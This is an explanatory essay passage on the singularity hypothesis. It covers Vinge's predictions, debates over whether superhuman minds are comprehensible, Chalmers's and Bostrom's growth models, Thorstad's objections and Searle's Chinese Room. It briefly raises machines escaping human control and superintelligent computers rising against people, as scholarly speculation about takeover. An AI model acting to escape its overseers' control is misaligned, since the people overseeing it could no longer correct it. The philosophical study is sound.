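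The last symptom on the 1993 list is that nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge joked that if something did, even the researchers responsible might be surprised and protest, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" If waking up means doing many kinds of intellectual work without step-by-step instructions, AI systems were doing so by 2026, as anyone can check. If it means becoming conscious, there is no accepted test, and nobody has shown whether today's models are conscious. What a chatbot says about its own consciousness is poor evidence, because it learned to talk about experience from people who have it.

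In his 1998 replies, Vinge moved from hardware to software. He now thought the most likely obstacle was what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware doubled in power every two years, this maximum would rise by the same fixed amount each time, and a thousandfold improvement in hardware would bring only about ten such gains. Vinge did not claim that the law was true and admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software, so nobody can test the law as it stands.

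Vinge proposed watching how programmers built large systems. If they kept using deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic methods resembling biology, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms. That meant between 2008 and 2013. In 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2026 the most capable AI systems were all neural networks that had learned most of what they did from examples. This is the clearest result among Vinge's signs, and it favours him. It shows that engineers found a way past the kind of programming he was worried about, but not that the resulting systems understand anything.

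Later versions of the list are less useful. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) added failing software projects, demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's Law, and software too weak to support radical hardware research. Large software projects have kept failing, but Vinge had said that some would fail in either case. Demand for hardware has not fallen behind, as AI companies are buying chips as fast as manufacturers can make them.

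Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In September 1998 he ranked "no Singularity" second among his scenarios, behind a very sudden takeoff. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

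### Goldfish, insects and minds beyond ours

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he started the 1998 discussion to hold people to one version of the singularity long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good and Stent. Thirteen did, but Good and Stent did not. Vinge was used to critics who denied that machines could have minds at all. These critics mostly accepted that machines could have minds and attacked his claim that people could not know what superhuman minds would be like.

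Vinge had compared the coming gap to the one between a goldfish and a human. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He thought goldfish were a bad comparison because they have no general understanding. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, adds that if superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, it would mean "a terrible failing" of the sciences that study the mind. Sullivan, whom he quotes, found the idea close to incoherent. Sullivan complained that people who expect superintelligence from AI rely on the principle that all general-purpose computers can compute the same things, and then assume that one of them will do something more.

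Finney took the comparison with insects more literally. A butterfly probably understands nothing, but its instincts contain a rough model of the world in which large animals are possible threats, and that model works quite well on humans. Lice and cockroaches do very well alongside people without understanding them. So humans might be able to predict a few simple things about superhuman minds even if they couldn't understand most of what those minds were thinking.

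Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and fell back on the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one, but might have extraordinarily good intuition supplied by everything going on beneath it. Sullivan thought companies were already rather like this. A chief executive with an ordinary brain makes decisions based on more information than any one person could process, and no single person fully understands a Boeing 747.

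By the end of the exchange, Hanson concluded that Vinge's singularity meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a fair complaint about the event-horizon idea, which had lost most of its content by then. It doesn't affect Good's loop, since machines could escape human control however well people understood them. Understanding might also come too late to be useful. Sullivan, in *Re: The Singularity*, likened the attempt at understanding to an old computer trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day.

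### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch goes further than anyone in the 1998 discussion by arguing that people can already understand everything that any mind can understand. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the main passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means a different kind of limit, Deutsch argues, then he is saying that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch regards as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

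Deutsch later applied the argument to machines. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can reproduce the computations of any other. Human brains can therefore think whatever an artificial general intelligence can, given enough time and memory, which technology can supply. On this view, weak superhumanity is possible but strong superhumanity is not, and no mind can surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a dog's.

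One weakness is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Suppose a woman works through the program of a superhuman mind by hand, one step at a time, for a billion years. She still might not understand any of that mind's thoughts. A participant in the online discussion says that as a small child he could have learned the steps of Boolean logic, but he would not have known why he was doing them or been able to work them out again if he forgot them.

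Another participant defends Deutsch by pointing out that he distinguishes computing from explaining. But then the universality of computers cannot by itself show that people can explain everything, and more depends on the reply to Rees. That reply also has a gap, because something people could never explain might still be explicable to another mind. Deutsch can rule this out only by assuming that human powers of explanation have no limit, which is what Rees doubted. Deutsch's best evidence is that people with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors have come to understand stars, germs and atoms. No chimpanzee has explained anything, so the step from no explanations to some may well be unlike any later step.

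Deutsch is critical of existing AI. He wrote in 2019 that computer programs "have no idea what they are doing or why", and he thinks a chatbot can get better at imitating thought without getting any closer to thinking. But he does not side with Searle or Penrose. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that artificial general intelligence must be possible, because a computer can in principle emulate anything the laws of physics allow objects to do, including what brains do.

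Deutsch could be persuaded that an AI has general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, though it would not convince Searle. For Deutsch, a correct theory alone would not necessarily be enough, because he thinks that choosing what to work on is a large part of thinking.

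## The growth assumption in equations, and the case against it

Runaway growth depends on the assumption that a machine's skill at design rises with the rest of its intelligence. Good left this assumption unstated, and Chalmers made it an explicit premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and several economists have since put versions of it into equations. In most of these, the outcome depends on whether each improvement adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement. Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe the assumption.

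### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He then argues from three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately keeps the term narrow, so if machines tried hard to design better machines and found the problem too difficult, that would show the argument was wrong rather than count as a defeater.

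His case for human-level AI starts from the brain, which he takes to be a machine that engineers will eventually copy closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He sets Searle's objection aside here by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

To get from AI to AI+, engineers need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. A learning algorithm is more promising, because engineers can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer.

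The step to superintelligence restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount, δ. If every machine in the series can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series never stops and eventually reaches superintelligence. Small increases might not add up to superintelligence, so Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the series passes that mark in 49 generations.

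The series depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish. If a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21 percent.

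Although the thesis says "always", Chalmers needs it to hold only for some class of systems that people can start building, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. His argument also works without general intelligence, provided that some one capacity, such as programming, helps its owner create systems with more of that capacity, and that the abilities people care about rise along with it. He finds such a rise more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

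Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers's 2012 reply to his critics, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If δ is a fixed amount, intelligence grows by the same amount each generation. If δ is a percentage, intelligence grows exponentially. In either case, it becomes infinite at a finite date only if the generations also come faster and faster.

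Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He expects gains of 10 percent to bring intellectual breakthroughs, and therefore gains of much more than 10 percent in the next generation. As an example, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

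Thorstad objects that this is a single point on a curve, from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, so the example seems to be about a talent for design rather than intelligence. Turing's machines also did not go on to design anything. These criticisms are hard to answer. The example shows at most that a small difference in ability can sometimes have very large effects.

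### Effort divided by difficulty

The proportionality thesis counts generations and leaves out time. Forty-nine generations could take five years or five thousand. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a formula that includes time:

$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \dfrac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. The formula is close to a truism, since it equates progress with effort divided by difficulty, so any interesting conclusion depends on what one assumes about the two terms.

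Suppose the machine does all the design work on itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, then

$\dfrac{dI}{dt} = cI$

and intelligence grows exponentially, always taking the same time to double. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a savings account paying 1 percent interest also grows exponentially, and that nobody calls this a wealth explosion.

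Now suppose that each gain makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I, which gives

$\dfrac{dI}{dt} = cI^2, \qquad I(t) = \dfrac{I_0}{1 - cI_0t}$

where I₀ is the starting level. The denominator reaches zero at time T = 1/(cI₀), and there the formula gives an infinite value. Intelligence has doubled when the denominator has fallen to one half, which happens at T/2. It doubles again in half the time that remains, and so on. If T is 18 months, the doublings come at 9 months, 13.5 months and 15.75 months, and intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.98 months.

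Bostrom's own figures, as Thorstad reports them, are slightly different: a doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain within 17.9 and infinity at 18. The difference comes from outside help. Bostrom assumes that before the machine contributes much to its own design, a constant effort by other people doubles its intelligence every 18 months. Call that effort c. His figures follow if those people carry on working after the machine has caught up with them:

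$\dfrac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I, \qquad t = \dfrac{18}{\ln 2}\,\ln\dfrac{2I}{I + c}$

The clock starts when I equals c, when people and machine are each doing half the work. Putting I = 2c into the solution gives 7.5 months for the first doubling, and I reaches infinity at exactly 18 months. The human effort matters most at the beginning and hardly at all by the end. If people stopped work when the clock started, I would take 13 months to double and 26 to reach infinity.

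Bostrom did not expect anything to become infinite. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his remark that the equations are "intended for illustration only" and his warning that their assumptions would fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. But he argued that the step to superintelligence would probably take years or less, perhaps only minutes. That conclusion needs evidence about recalcitrance, and illustrative equations do not provide it.

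### The population of 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recalled the date and noted that the population was still finite. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

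The curve worked well for a long time. On a hyperbola like Bostrom's, the population doubles whenever the time remaining halves. Starting from 1.6 billion in 1900, this gives 3.2 billion in 1963, which was about right. But it gives 6.4 billion in early 1995, when the real figure was roughly 5.7 billion, and 12.8 billion in early 2011, when the real figure was about 7 billion.

Thorstad uses the case of human population growth to warn against assuming that fast growth will last. That growth also had a plausible mechanism, since more people have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. The loop broke because richer families chose to have fewer children. An AI system that doubles its efficiency makes no such choice, so its loop will not break for that reason. But a loop that runs through software, chips and experiments could fail at many other points.

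### Where the runaway begins

Economists who study growth keep effort and difficulty apart more carefully than Bostrom did. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces their equation to a theory that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. The percentage rate at which A grows is then

$\text{growth rate of } A = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$

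The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort speeds up progress by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, which is less than two when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the rate of progress by $2^{\beta}$. If the number of human researchers stays the same, progress gradually slows toward zero.

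AI researchers would change this, because doubling the efficiency of their software would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. As A rises, growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. When β is 0.5, each doubling of A doubles the research effort but makes research 1.41 times as hard, so growth speeds up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.41, or 1.41. When β is 1.5, research becomes 2.83 times as hard while the effort still only doubles, so growth falls to 0.71 of its previous rate.

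| λ | β | λ/β | First three doublings | Time to a thousandfold gain | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 3.3 years | Infinity after 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months each | 10 years | The same rate for ever |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 12, 17 and 24 months | 75 years | Slower and slower growth |

All three cases look much the same during the first year. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found the same sensitivity across many models, where even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

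The equation treats the stock of chips as fixed, and A measures efficiency, so Ord says it describes "a labour explosion" and not an explosion of intelligence. It produces more of the same researchers, or faster ones, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Ord considers this a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Many identical researchers may also be worth less than they seem. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, defended the singularity hypothesis. A reader of the online announcement objected that a software company staffed entirely by copies of one person would be "a literal groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini replied that a company that keeps hiring has to take weaker and weaker candidates, while every copy of a talented engineer is as good as the first and can retrain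 in a new subject. The reader accepted that the first few copies would help but thought that further copies would add less and less.

Both could express their view as a value of λ. With β at 0.5, the loop still runs away if λ is 0.6 and stalls if λ is 0.4. The argument about Ava is too rough to distinguish between those two values of λ.

### How long each round takes

Chalmers describes a case in which machines need two years of their own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. In calendar time, the first round takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. The 10 percent hardly matters here, because this result depends on each round taking half as long as the one before.

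Ord proves this in general. If each round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, no matter how large the improvements are. Training a new model, testing it and building chips all take time, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could cut these times to almost nothing. Li and colleagues reach the same result in a different way, by showing that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents the blow-up in their model.

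Yudkowsky uses an example from physics to show how much a delay can matter. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 further fissions. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes, because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had alone caused 1.0006 further fissions per fission, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

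Delay therefore removes the infinite value, but it does not rule out a break in history. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, and Ord thinks a strong feedback loop would normally produce growth of this kind. He finds it plausible that AI capability would grow exponentially at the speed of human research, then faster than exponentially while AI shortens the rounds, then exponentially again at machine speed, until it approaches a ceiling. This finite growth could still include the hundredfold or thousandfold gain that Loosemore and Goertzel ask for.

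The date would be uncertain even if everyone agreed on the equation. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random and, as an illustration, take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a recent working paper. They assume that software efficiency initially doubles every four and a half months. Without delay, the smooth version of the equation reaches infinity in about 17 months. If each improvement adds 1 percent, nine out of ten runs reach infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles efficiency, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

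### Thorstad's case against the growth

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. Machines that surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, after a long period of accelerating growth, would be extraordinary, so he wants extraordinary evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough. This standard of evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the growth will fail.

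He expects failure mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish near the surface are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so he expects machines to face it too.

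The semiconductor example is less damaging than it looks. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the research effort, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and λ/β would have been about 5.

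The same figures affect Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who inferred from Moore's law that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Bostrom assumed that research effort had been roughly constant. Thorstad replies that it had risen eighteen-fold, and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware had risen too. That is true if recalcitrance means the effort needed for each doubling, but Bostrom defines it as the effort needed for one more unit. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many units as a doubling in 1971, so by Bostrom's definition recalcitrance fell steeply, though not quite as fast as 1/I.

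None of this shows that an AI loop would run away. People did most of the research on chips, and doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of researchers. Productivity also fell much more steeply in drug research, and nobody can assume that AI research is more like chip research than drug research. The figures do show that diminishing returns would stop a runaway only if they diminished fast enough to cancel the extra effort.

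Bottlenecks could stop this growth even if ideas stayed easy to find, because one slow step can hold up all the others. If a project takes 100 hours and AI can do 90 of them instantly, the other ten still remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. Thorstad, who takes the point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, mentions mining, power generation and factory construction as work that is hard to speed up thousands of times.

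Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of objection is that an intelligent agent looks for ways round an obstacle, whereas uranium does not try to push the control rods out of a reactor. That is a fair point about badly organised work, but less so about an experiment that takes a month whoever runs it. Bottlenecks count heavily against Bostrom's takeoff in minutes or days, but less against one that takes years, because even research limited to ten times its current speed could produce a great deal of progress. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve never changed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

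Thorstad also expects growth to run into physical limits, as chips already have. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them closer makes them overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a limit, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near it. Such limits mean that growth will eventually end, but we can't infer from them how far it will go first.

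Some ceilings may be much lower than the physical one. Ord's list includes a shortage of training data on things people cannot easily put into words. An AI that could not learn certain skills for that reason might stop well short of superintelligence, which would fit the view of critics who stress skill and experience.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown as fast, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would claim.

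Ord shows that whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points gives the stronger player odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 gives odds of a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one, and the same doubt applies to intelligence in general. Chalmers had already noted that his own argument could work on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

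This weakens Thorstad's evidence but does not help his opponents much. If the choice of scale is arbitrary, "exponential growth in intelligence" is not a clear prediction either, and Thorstad can fairly ask what a thousandfold gain in intelligence would let a machine do. The prediction that intelligence becomes infinite by a finite date depends less on the scale, since the logarithm of anything that grows without limit by some date also grows without limit by then. But the minimum length of a round rules that prediction out.

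### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

More than ten years before Thorstad's article, Yudkowsky argued that the whole dispute was about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He described three possibilities.

If returns are poor, growth fizzles out. Suppose that performance improves only with the logarithm of the work done. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the gain to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this future, engineers could build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but it would not be worth the cost.

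If returns are a little better, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky associates this view with Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. If returns are very good, one system improves itself explosively before it needs any new factories.

Yudkowsky argues for the explosion by appealing to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. People have since invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

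The evolutionary evidence counts against the fizzle, though Yudkowsky himself calls his version of it "incredibly oversimplified". Like the story of Turing, it covers only a short stretch of a long curve. It also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and natural selection did not get better at this as brains improved. His remark about reinvestment is the better argument, because it gives a reason to think that past growth is a poor guide to a future in which the researchers themselves improve. But it gives no value for the returns, and Yudkowsky presents the question as an open problem.

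Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have partly answered Thorstad by claiming less. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change what AI systems can do quickly enough to matter for safety.

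Thorstad's objections have much less force against the weaker claim, because diminishing returns build up over many rounds. He acknowledges that they may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A burst that made AI ten times as capable and then stopped would be compatible with nearly everything he says. But it would fall well short of what Loosemore and Goertzel require, so defenders who settle for it have given up much of what made the hypothesis remarkable.

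Measurements could narrow the disagreement, but Ord warns against expecting too much from them. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach infinity, though many people would take the early figures as the start of a hyperbola. Results from a limited period can be evidence for or against a runaway, but they cannot confirm it or rule it out unless researchers also know what form the equation takes outside the measured range.

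## Searle and Penrose: why running a program is said not to be understanding

Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence will keep growing. Searle granted for the sake of argument that computers would one day do everything Kurzweil predicted, in a 1999 review of a book by Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. But he argued that more computing power would bring them no closer to being conscious. He relied largely on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he had published in 1980. Penrose reached a similar conclusion from a theorem in logic. Vinge had conceded in 1993 that if either of them was right, there might never be a singularity.

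### The man in the room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the answer was not in the story. It relied on a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and set out to refute it. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs as useful tools for studying the mind.

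Searle imagines doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits locked in a room. He reads English but no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and for choosing which ones to hand back.
3. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions about the story. The characters he hands back are answers, and the English rules are the program.
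4. With practice, and with better rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.
5. He also answers questions about English stories, in the ordinary way.

People outside see equally good answers in both languages, but Searle understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case he has everything that Schank's computer has, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand its stories either. He thinks it understands nothing at all, rather than a little, as he understands a little German.

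In 1984 he stated the reasoning behind the example as three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal: their rules respond to the shapes of symbols and not to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or meanings.
3. Form (syntax) by itself neither constitutes meaning (semantics) nor suffices for it.

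It follows that no program is enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

Understanding here means grasping what the symbols mean. The argument gives no reason to expect the computer to make mistakes, since Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. He also accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine that does. He allows that an artificial machine might think too if it had the brain's power to cause mental states. He considers it an empirical question whether such a machine would need neurons, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

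Chalmers parodied Searle's three premises by arguing that recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. A recipe isn't crumbly, but a baker who follows it produces something that is. Similarly, a program does nothing until it runs on a computer, a physical object in which some voltages cause others. Searle had already answered something like this in 1980. He argued that the program requires only that physical states change in the right pattern, and that the man in the room supplies that pattern without understanding Chinese. His answer therefore depends heavily on whether he has described the room correctly.

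### Memorising the rule book

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

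This answer assumes that a person understands whatever any part of him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubts this, pointing out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the rules to someone with multiple personalities. Cole imagines a fuller conversation than Schank's programs could manage. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will express the memories and opinions of a character the program has created, not Searle's, and Searle will know nothing about that character. If anyone understands Chinese, it is that character, and Searle's ignorance of the language is no evidence that the character doesn't understand it.

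Penrose imagined a version of Searle's Chinese room as big as India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing. He thought it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could arise from their work without affecting their own consciousness.

Searle also complained that defenders of the systems reply insist that the system understands, when their only evidence is that it gives the right answers. The complaint is fair, because they have not shown that anything in the room understands Chinese. But Searle set out to prove that nothing in the room does, and the thought experiment shows only that *he* doesn't. This refutes the claim that whoever carries out a program's steps must come to understand what the program is about, but leaves open whether carrying them out could create understanding somewhere else.

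### A camera and some water pipes

Supporters of the robot reply concede more, agreeing that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is. They would put the computer in a robot that can see and move about, which would give it the kind of perceptual grounding that Good wanted for his machine. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to match.

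The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a little man in the head may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world. Another kind might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what it was. Many philosophers have since developed theories on which a mental state is about kiwis, for example, because kiwis cause it in the right way. If one of these theories is correct, a robot's symbols could have meaning without the robot being aware of that meaning. Searle rejected such theories because he thought a state could have meaning of its own only if it was at least potentially conscious. The two sides now disagree about what meaning is, so building a better robot would not resolve their disagreement. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad partly agrees with both sides. He thinks symbols need a connection to the senses and to movement, but that a robot with both might still lack the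 feeling of understanding.

In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The network produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the program has copied the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. He later added that nobody expects a perfect simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza.

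The comparison with digestion may be misleading. A computer that simulates a chess computer produces real chess moves, as good as the original's. Chalmers argues that a simulation has a property of the original whenever that property depends only on how the original's parts are organised. Digestion depends on more than organisation, but it is disputed whether understanding does.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland distrust intuitions about rooms and pipes. They imagine a man who waves a magnet in the dark to test the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. He sees nothing and declares the theory false. The theory is true, but he is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light.

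Gradual replacement is a harder case for Searle. Suppose surgeons replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that responded to every signal exactly as the neurons did. She would go on talking as before, because the rest of her brain would receive the same signals. Searle's view seems to imply, as the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out, that at some point she would stop meaning anything by her words, although nobody listening could tell. Searle could accept this or say that the chips happen to have the powers needed for meaning. But he could not say which powers those were. In 1999 he wrote that science had very little idea how the brain produces consciousness.

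Searle's position also makes it hard to explain why understanding evolved. Natural selection acts on what animals do. If a creature that merely processes information can behave exactly like one that understands, selection could not have favoured understanding. More than forty years after he published the argument, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus on whether it is sound.

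### What Searle made of superintelligence

In his 1999 review "I Married a Computer", Searle distinguishes two senses of "intelligent". He is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes the dog lacks, and this is true whatever anyone thinks. A pocket calculator is more intelligent than he is at arithmetic only in the sense that people built it to give them better results. He says the same of Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A man who had never heard of chess could follow the same program by hand, and for all he knew, the symbols might represent dance steps.

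Searle turned this distinction against Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in "What Your Computer Can't Know", which The New York Review of Books published in its issue of 9 October 2014. His argument, much of which New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes, goes roughly like this:

1. The electrical states of a computer change whether or not anyone is there, but the changes count as computation only because conscious people can interpret them that way.
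2. So a computer has no intelligence, beliefs or desires of its own.
3. A machine that maliciously set out to destroy us would need real motives, and real motives require consciousness.
4. So superintelligent computers will not rise up against us by themselves.

Searle accepts that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but he finds it unrealistic that computers would set out to do so because of their own beliefs and desires.

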